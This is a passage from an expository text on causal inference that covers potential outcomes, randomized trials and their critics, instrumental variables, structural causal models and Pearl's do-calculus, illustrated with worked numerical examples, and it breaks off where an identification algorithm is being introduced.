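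The definition also misses some causes even with all past information. If a central bank foresees every inflationary shock and sets its interest rate to cancel it exactly, inflation varies only by unpredictable noise, and past interest rates don't help to forecast it. The definition then doesn't count interest rates as a cause of inflation, even though the bank is using them to control it.

Economists still use the test to find out whether one series helps to forecast another, and it suits that purpose well. Neuroscientists apply it to recordings from different parts of the brain to look for likely directions of influence. A hidden source could well be driving both parts with different delays, so a positive result is better treated as a lead to test by experiment.

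### No symbol for intervening

Suppes and Granger had no notation for what would happen to Y if someone set X. They hoped that predicting Y from X, with enough observed history, would give the same answer.

Wright came closer, because his method gives both the observed difference in Y and the effect of changing X. In the small example with coefficients of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, people whose X is one standard deviation above average have a Y that is 0.5 above average, but raising everyone's X by one standard deviation would raise Y by only 0.3. However, he wrote the relation as Y = 0.3X + 0.4Z + noise, with an ordinary equals sign, so he had to explain in words or with arrows that it was causal. According to Pearl, Trygve Haavelmo was the first to assert, in 1943, that an economist who writes such an equation has an experiment in mind.

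## The view that causes are what experiments measure

Haavelmo's economist only imagined an experiment, but agricultural statisticians were running real ones and had a notation for what they measured. In 1923 Jerzy Neyman assigned each plot in a field trial several possible yields, one for each crop variety that could be sown there, although a farmer could harvest only one. He published this in Polish, and the English translation appeared only in 1990. In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) could trace the idea back only to a paper that Neyman read in 1935. Fisher contributed the rule that experimenters should assign treatments to plots at random. In 1974 the statistician Donald Rubin applied the notation to causal questions in general, including those in studies without random assignment.

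### Two outcomes for each patient

The theory starts with units, such as patients, plots or schoolchildren. Each unit has a potential outcome with the treatment, Y₁, and another without it, Y₀. The causal effect on that unit is Y₁ − Y₀. An effect is therefore always relative to an alternative. For example, the effect of open surgery on a kidney-stone patient is defined only in comparison with the other operation or with no operation.

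Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same unit, which Holland called the fundamental problem of causal inference. A fourth-grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic course can't spend the same year on the old one. When people flip a light switch, they assume the room would have stayed dark if they hadn't, though they would be less sure if the light had been flickering by itself. Such assumptions are seldom justified for patients, so statisticians estimate the average effect over a group instead.

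Take four patients, with 1 for recovery and 0 for no recovery:

| Patient | Treated (Y₁) | Untreated (Y₀) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect is 0.25. Suppose the doctors treat only A and B. Both recover and C and D don't, so the observed difference in recovery rates is 1, four times the true average effect.

### Selection bias and randomization

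To see where the error comes from, write E for an average, then subtract and add the recovery rate that the treated patients would have had without treatment:

E(Y₁ | treated) − E(Y₀ | untreated)
= [E(Y₁ | treated) − E(Y₀ | treated)] + [E(Y₀ | treated) − E(Y₀ | untreated)]

The top line is the difference the doctors observe. Below it, the left-hand bracket is the effect on the patients they treated, and the right-hand bracket is selection bias, which is how much the groups would have differed if nobody had been treated. When the doctors treat A and B, each bracket equals 0.5. Half of the observed difference exists because B would have recovered anyway. The other half is a real effect, but it is larger than the average effect for all four patients because the doctors treated the only patient who benefits.

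Now let chance decide which two patients get the treatment. There are six equally likely pairs:

| Treated | Observed difference | Effect on the treated | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and C | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| A and D | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B and D | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C and D | −0.5 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

This works for any table of outcomes because random assignment makes every patient equally likely to end up in a given group. The expected value of Y₀ is therefore the same in both groups, and the bias averages out to zero. For the same reason, the expected effect on the treated equals the average effect on everyone. The experimenter doesn't need the list of other causes of recovery that Cartwright's definition required.

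None of the six allocations, however, gives the right answer of 0.25. Randomization removes the bias on average, but the error in a single trial is likely to be small only if the trial is large. With 1,000 patients like each of the four, about 98% of random allocations would give a difference between 0.22 and 0.28. If doctors instead treated only the patients like A and B, they would still see a difference of 1.

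Fisher used the list of possible allocations to test whether a result could be due to chance. Suppose the draw selects A and B, and the treated patients recover while the others don't. If the treatment had no effect on anyone, the same two patients would have recovered under every allocation, and only one allocation in six would have produced a difference as large as 1. The result is therefore weak evidence of an effect. Neyman wanted to test a different hypothesis, that the average effect is zero, and told Fisher that effects on single plots were "uninteresting and academic" if the averages were equal. But his hypothesis allows the treatment to help some units and harm others, so it doesn't determine the missing outcomes, and Fisher's test can't be used for it.

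The notation relies on two assumptions, which Rubin together called the stable unit treatment value assumption. One is that treating one unit doesn't affect another. Vaccines violate it because a vaccinated child protects the rest of the class. Raudenbush (2018) says in *On randomized experimentation in education* that most trials in American education now assign whole classrooms or schools, partly so that teachers in the comparison group don't pick up the new method from colleagues. The other assumption is that the treatment has only one version, which isn't true of "open surgery" in the kidney-stone table.

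### Patients who don't take the treatment

An experimenter can usually randomize only who is offered a treatment. Some people who are offered it refuse, and some who aren't get it elsewhere. Comparing people by whether they took the treatment therefore brings back selection bias. The experimenter can avoid this bias by comparing everyone who was offered the treatment with everyone who wasn't, but that measures the effect of the offer rather than of the treatment.

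Suppose that 50% of the people offered a drug take it, and that 10% of the others get hold of it anyway. Of those with the offer, 60% recover, against 50% of the rest. The offer has raised uptake by 0.4 and recovery by 0.1. If nobody does the opposite of what the experimenter intended, 10% of people take the drug with or without the offer, 50% never take it, and 40% take it only if offered. These last are the compliers. The offer makes no difference to anyone else, so the whole gain in recovery comes from them:

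0.1 = 0.4 × effect on compliers

The effect on compliers is therefore 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. Economists call the offer an instrumental variable. Guido Imbens and Joshua Angrist, who gave the ratio this interpretation in 1994, named it the local average treatment effect. It depends on several assumptions:

- Chance alone decides who gets the offer.
- The offer changes whether some people take the drug.
- The offer affects recovery only through the drug.
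- Nobody takes the drug only when it is not offered.
- One person's offer doesn't affect anyone else, and the drug is the same for all who take it.

The uptake figures can confirm that the offer leads more patients to take the drug, but the data can't establish that the offer affects recovery only through the drug. If the letter making the offer also told patients to rest, and this raised everyone's chance of recovery by 0.05, only the remaining 0.05 of the gain would be due to the drug. The effect on compliers would then be 0.125, half the calculated figure.

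Individual compliers cannot be identified, because a patient who was offered the drug and took it might have taken it anyway. The result also leaves out people who refuse the drug, though they would have to take it if a government made it compulsory. Ibeling and Icard (2023), in *Comparing Causal Frameworks*, regard such refusals as a sign that "treatment" was a poor choice of variable. It has to be split into two variables, offer and uptake, because an experimenter can set only the offer.

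### Measuring an effect without a definition of cause

Suppes had to define "cause" before anyone could apply his theory, but a doctor can measure a treatment's effect without such a definition. She tosses a coin to decide whether each patient gets the treatment, then compares the recovery rates. She can do this even if she shares Russell's doubts about causation. Similarly, people used thermometers long before physicists could say what temperature was.

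Later theorists could therefore check a formula against what an experiment would show, instead of relying on their intuitions. For instance, the rule "adjust for anything strongly associated with both the treatment and the outcome" gives 83% for treatment A in the infection version of the kidney-stone table, but a large trial would give about 78%.

But a trial still relies on causal assumptions, which Cartwright summarizes as "No causes in, no causes out." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who sets a barometer's needle by hand, but chooses each setting by looking up the air pressure. The needle will still predict storms without causing them. Choosing the settings by coin toss prevents this, but it doesn't prevent a placebo effect, in which patients recover because somebody gave them a pill, whatever was in it. To account for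 that effect, the experimenter has to know that expectations can affect recovery, and has to give the comparison group a pill that looks the same.

### No causation without manipulation

Holland went further and argued that only things that could in principle be treatments in an experiment are causes. He and Rubin had coined the motto "no causation without manipulation". The words "in principle" allow for experiments that would be unethical or impractical, so smoking qualifies as a cause of lung cancer. Holland interpreted the 1950s dispute about smoking in these terms. Fisher had suggested that smokers might differ genetically from non-smokers, in which case smoking would be merely a sign of a genetic attribute. But people can smoke more or less, and one reply to Fisher was that the rate of lung cancer rose with the amount people smoked and was lower among those who had stopped.

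Sex and race don't qualify, according to Holland. If a student did well in an exam because her teacher coached her, we can ask how she would have done without coaching. If someone says she did well "because she is a woman", there is no such question, since nobody could change that and still have the same unit. All the sentence can mean is that women did better than men. (He found "because she studied" hard to classify. An experimenter could stop her from studying, but that would be something done to her, not her own choice.)

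However, whether something is an attribute or a treatment depends on the choice of unit. Dairy farmers can inseminate cows with sperm sorted by sex. Sex is an attribute of the calf, but it can be a treatment for the pregnancy. A farmer could toss a coin for each cow to decide which sperm to use, and so find out how the calf's sex affects the difficulty of the birth.

Researchers can handle race in a similar way when the question is about discrimination. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés and assigned the names at random. Résumés with names common among white Americans received about 50% more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans. The unit is an employer reading a résumé, and the treatment is the name at the top. The experiment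 doesn't measure how race affected the schools that real applicants went to, which would require a different comparison.

The motto is good advice because it makes anyone who says that race affects earnings specify which change they mean. It is less convincing as an account of what causes are, because the moon causes tides although nobody can move it. Holland could reply that moving it is possible in principle, but we would know the result of that "experiment" only from the theory of gravity. In *Causation and Manipulation*, Greiner asks whether researchers actually follow the principle. Structural causal models usually allow interventions on every variable, a difference that Ibeling and Icard consider important for method but inessential to the theory.

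### Objections to trials

Even a very large trial reveals only the average effect. The recovery rates for the four patients are 50% with treatment and 25% without. Four different patients with outcomes (1,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0) would give the same rates, but in that group the treatment helps two people and harms one.

Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton have made the best-known case that people expect too much of randomized trials. *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials* (2018) quotes a manual from the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank which told readers that a randomized evaluation gives a programme's true impact because it has eliminated every other factor. This confuses the result of one trial with the average over many. Their reply to critics, *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials* (2018), compares an unbiased estimate to the shots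 of an archer who misses by two feet to the left half the time and by two feet to the right the other half.

Fisher answered that randomization lets the experimenter calculate how large the error is likely to be. Deaton and Cartwright accept this but show that researchers often get the calculation wrong. The economist Alwyn Young rechecked 53 papers with a version of Fisher's test. For 30 to 40% of the individual results reported as significant, he couldn't reject the hypothesis that the treatment affected no one. A few extreme cases can also make the standard test unreliable, as when a handful of patients account for most medical spending. In a simulation with an average effect of zero, the test wrongly found an effect 14% of the time with 25 people in each group, and 6% of the time with 500. These problems are good reasons to distrust small trials, but not to prefer a study in which doctors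 choose which patients to treat, because the bias there doesn't shrink as the study grows.

Deaton and Cartwright also object that randomizing ignores what people already know. In the 1970s, doctors developed a machine that supplies oxygen to newborn babies whose lungs are failing, and mortality in early use fell from 80% to 20%. The developers felt obliged to run a trial anyway. The one baby given conventional treatment died, and the 11 on the machine lived. Other doctors still wanted a standard trial. In that trial, four of the ten babies given conventional treatment died, and all nine on the machine lived. Deaton and Cartwright think trials are most useful for persuading people who don't trust the experimenter's prior knowledge, and this case suggests that patients may die in trials run for that purpose.

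Their most important objection is that a result from one place may not hold in another. A treatment usually needs other conditions to work, and these vary. Payments to families who send their children to school raised attendance in 25 of 29 estimates from various countries, but the estimates ranged from −8 to +38 percentage points. Applying a treatment to everyone can also change the conditions. Fertilizer may raise the income of the few farmers in a trial, but lower all farmers' incomes if they all use it and the price of the crop falls.

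Raudenbush, who defends trials, describes a case that supports this objection. Tennessee randomly assigned kindergarten pupils and teachers in 79 schools to small or large classes, and the pupils in small classes learned more. California then spent about a billion dollars on smaller classes, but the results were disappointing. The state had to hire many new and apparently unskilled teachers, and richer districts drew good teachers away from poorer ones. But Raudenbush also notes that some earlier non-randomized studies suggested that large classes were better, almost certainly because good teachers attract more pupils. He thinks researchers can often use natural experiments, such as a change in the school starting age, instead of random assignment, but can seldom evaluate a planned programme without it.

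Etsuji Suzuki and Tyler VanderWeele replied more generally that other methods have all the problems of trials "plus problems of their own". Deaton and Cartwright answer that every method has its own assumptions, and that researchers have to judge case by case whether these hold. They are right that no ranking can settle every case, and Cook (2018) lists twenty-six assumptions that a single trial must meet to deserve the name "gold standard". Still, an experimenter can make sure that treatment is assigned at random, while nobody can guarantee that an observational study has measured every confounder.

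Basu (2018) says in *The trials of randomized control* that researchers have to rely on intuition when they apply results elsewhere. Deaton and Cartwright reject this and recommend, with some reservations, the work of Pearl and Elias Bareinboim, who used causal graphs to prove which results carry over from one population to another, given how the two differ. Deaton and Cartwright note that Pearl and Bareinboim's method requires the knowledge of other causes that trials were supposed to make unnecessary. Pearl replies that researchers can know a good deal about how two populations differ even if they know nothing about what confounds a treatment.

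## The view that causes are structural equations

Such knowledge is usually about mechanisms. A surgeon who has seen no data from another hospital may still know that doctors there use a different rule to choose between operations, and that large stones are as hard to remove there as anywhere. Pearl and the philosophers Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines developed a theory in which each mechanism corresponds to one equation. X is a cause of Y if replacing the equation for X, while keeping the others the same, can change Y.

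### Replacing one equation

The idea comes from economics. Haavelmo suggested in 1943 that economists could work out the effect of a policy by altering an equation in their model. Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, asked when a coefficient in a system of equations has a causal meaning. Economic variables often depend on each other, as price and quantity do. Wold and Strotz treated such a loop as an approximation to a chain of causes, or as a description of the state in which the chain settles. They called the alteration "wiping out". If a government fixes the price of bread, the economist deletes the equation by which the market sets the price and puts the fixed price into all the others.

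Pearl says he learned how wiping out equations relates to graphs from a lecture Spirtes gave in Uppsala in 1991. One slide showed how a causal graph changes when somebody manipulates a variable. Wiping out a variable's equation means erasing the arrows into it.

In his 1996 lecture Pearl used a small electrical circuit to show why ordinary algebra isn't enough. One component doubles its input and the next adds 1:

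Y = 2X

Z = Y + 1

Suppose the equations Y = 2X and Z = Y + 1 describe a circuit. If an engineer forces Y to 0, Y = 0 replaces the equation for Y, and Z is 1. The same two equations can be rewritten as X = Y/2 and Y = Z − 1, which have the same solutions. But now replacing the equation for Y with Y = 0 gives X = 0 and leaves Z undetermined. The rewritten equations describe a different circuit, in which Z affects Y and Y affects X. To predict what an intervention will do, we need to know which equation belongs to which variable, and the arrows of a graph record this.

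Early economists used the word "autonomy" for the assumption that one mechanism can change without changing the others. It allows an engineer to predict what a circuit will do after damage that its designer never considered. It also helps with the moon, which caused trouble for Holland's motto, because the theory of gravity describes a mechanism from which we can calculate what would happen to the tides if a meteor knocked the moon off course. (Some philosophers deny that every causal system comes apart into separate mechanisms like this.)

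Wright had to assume that effects were additive. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, left the form of every equation open, so a graph shows only which variables appear on the right-hand side of each equation. For example, Y can be the product of two coin tosses, and the graph will still have an arrow from each toss to Y.

With independent background variables, the probabilities also split into one factor for each mechanism. For the kidney-stone patients,

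P(z, x, y) = P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z).

The middle factor describes how doctors chose the operation. Ordering the same operation x for everyone deletes that factor and leaves P(z) × P(y | x, z). Summing this over the two stone sizes gives the adjustment formula again. James Robins had published a formula of this kind in 1986, and Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines derived it for graphs.

### Reading independence off a graph

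A graph also implies that some variables are independent of others, which is something data can contradict. Three arrangements of arrows matter:

- In a chain, such as smoking → tar → cancer, the ends are correlated. If smoking affects cancer only through tar in the lungs and the two have no common cause, then among people with equal amounts of tar, knowing who smokes doesn't help to predict who gets cancer.
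- In a fork, such as barometer ← air pressure → storm, the ends are correlated until we know the pressure.
- In a collider, such as first die → total ← second die, the ends start out independent. Once we know that the total is 7, however, learning that the first die shows 3 reveals that the second shows 4.

Learning about an effect of the collider, for instance whether somebody won a bet on the total, also makes the two dice dependent.

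D-separation extends this to graphs of any size. A path is any sequence of arrows joining two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A set of variables W blocks a path if the middle variable of a chain or fork on the path is in W. W also blocks a path that contains a collider if neither the collider nor any of its effects is in W. If W blocks every path between X and Y, then W d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given W in every model with that graph.

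This guarantee rests on the causal Markov condition, under which a variable is independent of everything except its effects once its direct causes are fixed. The condition holds whenever the background variables are independent of one another. With a variable's direct causes fixed, only its own background variable can still make it vary, and that background variable is independent of everything the variable doesn't affect. A model of Sober's two lamps violates the condition if the button is the only common cause it includes. Adding a variable for whether the press worked restores the condition.

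With d-separation, Pearl could say which variables to adjust for. According to his back-door criterion, a set of variables is sufficient if it contains no effect of the treatment and blocks every path between treatment and outcome that has an arrow pointing into the treatment. Stone size meets this criterion, but the infection doesn't. The criterion is also useful in cases that are hard to judge by intuition. In one of Pearl's graphs, a confounder is the common effect of two earlier variables, one linked to the treatment and the other to the outcome. A researcher has to adjust for this confounder, but doing so opens a path on which it is a collider, so she must adjust for another variable to block that path.

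### When two paths cancel

D-separation lets us derive from a graph which independences to expect in the data. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines wanted to do the reverse and infer the graph from the data. For this they needed another assumption, faithfulness, which is that the data contain no independences except those that d-separation implies.

Suppose that X and Y are independent but Z is correlated with both. If Z were a cause of X, the connection between Z and Y would make X and Y dependent, unless something cancelled it. Faithfulness rules out such cancellation, so Z is not a cause of X. By the same argument, Z is not a cause of Y. We can therefore draw a causal conclusion from correlations without an experiment or any information about time.

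The central bank that offsets every inflationary shock is an exception. Suppose a shock raises inflation directly by 1 point. It also leads the bank to raise its interest rate by 2 points, each of which lowers inflation by half a point. The effects along the two paths add up to

1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.

Shocks and inflation are therefore uncorrelated, although the graph has two open paths from one to the other. A researcher who assumes faithfulness will conclude that shocks don't affect inflation.

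Defenders of the assumption point out that an exact cancellation would be an extraordinary coincidence if the strengths of the effects were unrelated. This is a good argument for stones and surgeons, but not for central banks, thermostats or the body's temperature control, whose purpose is to cancel disturbances. Approximate cancellation is also a problem because it can leave a correlation too small to distinguish from zero, such as a true correlation of 0.02 in a sample of 1,000.

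Even when data are faithful to the causal graph, they are usually consistent with several graphs. Bareinboim and colleagues compare the chain X → Z → Y with the chain Y → Z → X. Suppose the first variable in each chain is a fair coin, and each later variable copies the one before it with a 10% chance of error. Both chains then produce the same observational distribution, in which X and Y are independent given Z. But setting X to 1 makes Y equal 1 with probability 0.82 in the chain that starts at X and 0.5 in the chain that starts at Y.

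### The three rules of the do-calculus

Given a graph, the do-calculus provides three rules for rewriting expressions that contain do( ). Each rule applies only if X and W together d-separate Z from Y after certain arrows are removed from the graph. X, Y, Z and W can each stand for a set of variables, and X and W may be empty.

Rule 1, ignoring an observation:

P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

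Erase the arrows into X.

Rule 2, exchanging an action for an observation:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), z, w)

Erase the arrows into X and the arrows out of Z.

Rule 3, ignoring an action:

P(y | do(x), do(z), w) = P(y | do(x), w)

Erase the arrows into X, and then the arrows into every variable in Z that has no directed path to W.

Rule 1 is d-separation in the system after the intervention on X. For Rule 2, erasing the arrows out of Z leaves only the paths that could relate Z to Y without Z affecting Y. If X and W block all of these paths, it makes no difference whether somebody set Z or we only observed its value. For Rule 3, erasing the arrows into Z leaves only the paths by which setting Z could affect Y.

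The odd proviso in Rule 3 deals with cases like this one. An assistant logs whether the barometer has fallen. With the earlier probabilities for barometers and storms, a storm comes on 74% of the days when the log records a fall. If somebody has pushed the needle down by hand, the log also records a fall, but the chance of a storm is only 50%. So we can't drop the action from the expression, even though barometers don't cause storms. Because the needle affects the log, the proviso keeps the arrow from air pressure to the needle. That leaves an open path from the needle to the storm, so Rule 3 doesn't apply.

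Deriving the adjustment formula for the kidney stones now takes two steps. Rule 3 turns P(z | do(x)) into P(z), because the operation doesn't affect the stone's size, and Rule 2 turns P(y | do(x), z) into P(y | x, z). In 1995 Pearl left open whether the rules were enough to derive every identifiable effect, and later work proved that they are.

### The front-door formula

The rules can also give an answer when nobody has measured the confounder. Pearl imagines the tobacco industry and its opponents agreeing on a graph. A gene affects both smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher had suggested, and smoking may cause cancer as well. If they have data only on smoking and cancer, they can't separate the two influences, because any data would fit either extreme. They then measure the tar in people's lungs. They assume that smoking affects cancer only through tar, and that the gene affects tar only through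 smoking:

smoking (X) → tar (M) → cancer (Y)

smoking (X) ← gene → cancer (Y)

Splitting by the amount of tar gives

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | do(x)) P(y | do(x), m).

Both terms contain a do( ), which the rules can remove.

1. P(m | do(x)) = P(m | x), by Rule 2. Without the arrow from smoking to tar, the only path between them runs through the gene and cancer, and cancer is a collider on it.
2. P(y | do(x), m) = P(y | do(x), do(m)), by Rule 2 in the opposite direction. No rule removes the do( ) from this term directly, so we add another one. Without the arrows into smoking and out of tar, no path joins tar to cancer.
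3. P(y | do(x), do(m)) = P(y | do(m)), by Rule 3. Without the arrows into smoking and into tar, smoking has no arrows left.
4. P(y | do(m)) = Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′), which is the adjustment formula with smoking as the variable to adjust for. The only back-door path from tar to cancer is tar ← smoking ← gene → cancer, and smoking blocks it. (The mark on x′ distinguishes the smoking habits we average over from the habit x we are asking about.)

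Putting these together gives the front-door formula:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(m | x) Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′) P(x′).

The gene has disappeared, and so has every do( ).

Here is an invented population. Half the people smoke. Tar is present in 90% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers, and the rates of cancer are:

| | No tar | Tar |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 10% | 30% |
| Smokers | 50% | 70% |

Among smokers the overall rate is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68, and among non-smokers it is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.12. The observed difference is 0.56.

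To find the effect of smoking, start with the effect of tar. If everyone had tar in their lungs, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5. If nobody had, it would be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3. Then

everyone smokes: 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.48

nobody smokes: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32

Smoking raises the rate of cancer by 0.16, and the gene accounts for the other 0.40 of the difference.

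As Pearl notes, statisticians had long warned researchers not to adjust for anything the treatment affects. The infection in the kidney-stone example shows why. Ordinary adjustment for tar would also go wrong. It compares smokers with non-smokers who have the same amount of tar, so it gives 0.40, the part that smoking doesn't cause. The front-door formula uses the tar measurement in two stages and gives the right answer if the graph is correct.

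### Seeing, doing and imagining

Bareinboim and colleagues distinguish three levels, and the front-door calculation goes from the lowest, seeing, to the second, doing. In one of their invented examples, about a drug, the answer is different at each level.

Suppose a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. With a certain drug, every resistant patient survives and every other patient dies. Without it, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors can't see resistance, but 95% of resistant patients have high blood pressure and no other patients do. Doctors give the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without.

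- Seeing: 74% of the patients who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who didn't.
- Doing: if everyone took the drug, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would.
- Imagining: of the patients who died without the drug, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken it. Of those who survived without it, about 89% would have died.

A complete structural causal model gives all these figures, but scientists seldom have one. They have data from one level and want an answer on another, which data alone rarely provide. Bareinboim and colleagues' causal hierarchy theorem establishes that if a structural causal model is drawn at random from any smooth distribution over the possible models, the probability that a lower level fixes all the answers on a higher level is zero.

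Seeing never fixes doing. Suppose there are four equally common types of patient:

| Type | Takes the pill? | Recovers? | Would recover if made to take it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | No | Yes | Yes |
| C | No | No | Yes |
| D | Yes | No | No |

Half of those who take the pill recover, and so do half of those who don't. A useless pill would produce the same data. Yet if everyone took this pill, three quarters would recover, because it would cure the type C patients, who don't choose to take it and don't recover without it.

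Experiments have a limit of the same kind. Let U be a fair coin, and let another fair coin decide whether a patient gets a treatment (X = 1) or not (X = 0). Let Y = 1 mean that the patient lives. Compare two possible mechanisms:

Y = U

Y = X xor U

The expression "X xor U" equals 1 if exactly one of X and U is 1. With either mechanism, half of all patients live whether doctors treat everyone or nobody, so no trial, however large, could distinguish them. But the mechanisms differ on what would have happened to a patient who was treated and died. If Y = U, his U was 0 and he would have died anyway. If Y = X xor U, his U was 1 and he would have lived without the treatment. Across all patients, the treatment has no effect on anyone if Y = U, but saves half of them and kills the other half if Y = X xor U.

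Bareinboim and colleagues discuss a close variant of this case, adapted from Pearl. They acknowledge that some writers, including the statistician Philip Dawid, doubt whether counterfactuals mean anything. The example gives these doubts some support, since no experiment on X could show which mechanism is the real one. But a biologist who found out how the treatment works might be able to tell, and a court deciding whether a doctor killed a patient would want to know.

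The theorem has exceptions. If a light is on exactly when its switch is on, experiments with the switch determine every counterfactual about the light. Engineers build many such mechanisms on purpose, so "almost all" refers to mathematically possible models, not to actual systems. The theorem also doesn't rule out the inferences made with the kidney-stone table or with tar, because those used a graph as well as data, and a missing arrow in a graph is a claim about interventions.

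### The comparison with computation

In their introduction, Bareinboim and colleagues compare the formalization of causation with the formalization of computation, which led to the theory of computer science and the modern computer. Philosophers from David Hume to J. L. Mackie had studied causation semi-formally, and formalizing it has produced a growing number of algorithms and applications.

The passage, from a chapter written for a volume in Pearl's honour, gives only a short argument for the comparison. Turing's definition of computation and the structural definition of causation are most alike in making it possible to prove that something can't be done. Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. The hierarchy theorem is a similar result, but the barrier it describes is separate from the limits of computers, and neither extra computing time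 nor extra data from a lower level helps. However, Turing built computation out of steps such as reading and writing a symbol, which someone can understand without knowing what computing is. A structural causal model is built out of mechanisms, and it is less clear that anyone could understand those without already having some idea of a cause.

### Where the graph comes from

The answer in the smoking example depends heavily on the graph. Suppose the gene doesn't exist, and smoking causes cancer both through tar and in some other way. A graph of this situation fits the invented figures just as well, but it makes the effect of smoking 0.56 instead of 0.16. More data on smoking, tar and cancer would not help us choose between the graphs, because the front-door graph can fit any figures for these three variables. Pearl called his own model simplistic, partly because the two sides might not agree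 that tar is the only route.

Critics object that the causal knowledge therefore comes from outside the data. Pearl agrees, and says the basic limitation of his method is that its results rest on causal assumptions that observational studies usually can't test. Some graphs imply independences that data could refute, and assuming faithfulness can narrow the choice of graphs further, but seldom to a single one. A cautious researcher can't avoid the problem by assuming very little. Assuming less means adding arrows to the graph, which never makes an effect easier to identify unless the researcher also assumes something about the form of the equations, and a researcher can't identify any effect from a graph with every possible arrow and confounder.

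Pearl's defence is that every causal conclusion from an observational study needs some causal assumption, and that a graph at least makes the assumptions explicit. He illustrates this with a problem from the statistician William Cochran. Farmers fumigate soil to kill eelworms, which damage oats, and researchers want to know the total effect on the crop. The farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and their choice depends on how many eelworms there were last year, which nobody measured. Researchers can count the eelworms before fumigation, after it, and at the end of the season. One assumption is that the eelworms present before fumigation can harm the crop only through the eelworms present later, so the graph has no arrow from the earlier eelworms directly to the crop.

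Pearl uses this graph to derive a formula for the effect that contains only measured quantities. The graph also shows which unmeasured causes would make the formula wrong. The formula is still correct if something unmeasured affects both the crop and the number of eelworms just after fumigation, but no formula based on these measurements will work if something unmeasured affects both the crop and the number at the end of the season. A critic who suspects that wet soil affects both the crop and the end-of-season number can name the arrows missing from the graph, and the researchers can then measure the moisture.

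## How much the do-calculus can derive

A researcher who fails to find a formula for the effect in the eelworm example hasn't shown that none exists. She may have applied the three rules in the wrong order, or the problem may need a fourth rule that nobody has thought of. Or the graph and the measurements may not determine the effect, in which case she should stop looking for a formula and measure something else.

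Pearl proved in 1995 that the do-calculus is sound, meaning that every formula it yields gives the right effect in every model with the given graph. He also conjectured that it is complete, meaning that whenever an effect is identifiable, a formula for it can be derived using the rules of the do-calculus and ordinary probability.

An incomplete do-calculus couldn't derive some facts about interventions that follow from the definition of a structural causal model. If the calculus is complete, then whenever its rules can't derive an effect, the graph and the data don't determine that effect. A completeness theorem would be a good example of what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, because it would cover every graph and every effect. It couldn't establish that the definition resembles the everyday notion of a cause, because it compares the rules only with the definition.

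### Two models with the same data

An effect is identifiable if any two models with the same graph and the same observational distribution agree on it. We can prove that an effect is not identifiable by finding two such models that disagree on it.

The simplest case has an arrow from X to Y and a hidden common cause of both, like smoking and cancer before anyone measured tar. Shpitser and Pearl (2008), in *Complete Identification Methods for the Causal Hierarchy*, call it the bow-arc graph because of its shape. In one model X is a fair coin, and Y equals X with probability 0.9. In the other, X copies a hidden fair coin, and Y equals the hidden coin with probability 0.9. Both produce these data:

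| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| X = 1 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| X = 0 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

If somebody sets X to 1, the probability that Y = 1 is 0.9 in the first model and 0.5 in the second, where X has no influence on Y. Both models fit the graph, because an arrow allows an influence without requiring one. A formula for the effect would have to give both 0.9 and 0.5 from the same four numbers, so no such formula exists.

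The data still narrow the answer down. Half the population already has X = 1, and setting X to 1 would change nothing for them, so at least 45% of everyone would have Y = 1 and at least 5% would have Y = 0. Anywhere from none to all of the other half could have Y = 1, so the probability is between 0.45 and 0.95.

### The recursive algorithm

It is harder to prove that the rules never miss an identifiable effect. Pearl's 2000 book contained an algorithm inspired by the calculus, but Jin Tian and Pearl later found that it was incomplete. They then devised a better one, and in 2006 two pairs of researchers independently used it to prove the conjecture that the rules are complete. Shpitser and Pearl did so in *Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models*. Yimin Huang and Marco Valtorta first proved in *Identifiability in Causal Bayesian Networks*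 that the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, then reproduced each of the algorithm's steps with the three rules in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*.

Huang and Valtorta also found that Rules 2 and 3 are enough. Whenever Rule 1 lets us ignore an observation, we can instead use Rule 2 to exchange that observation for an action and then Rule 3 to drop the action.

The rules don't specify the order in which to apply them, as *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) notes, but the algorithm does. It works with what later writers call districts. A district is a group of measured variables that hidden common causes link together, either directly or in a chain. In the smoking graph, the gene links smoking (X) and cancer (Y), so these two form one district, and tar (M) is a district by itself. The observational distribution splits into one factor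 for each district:

P(x, m, y) = P(m | do(x)) × P(x, y | do(m))

Each factor describes how the variables in a district would behave if somebody set the variables outside it, and we can always compute these factors from the data. In this example, the factors are P(m | x) and P(x) P(y | x, m).

To find the effect of smoking on cancer, the algorithm goes through three steps:

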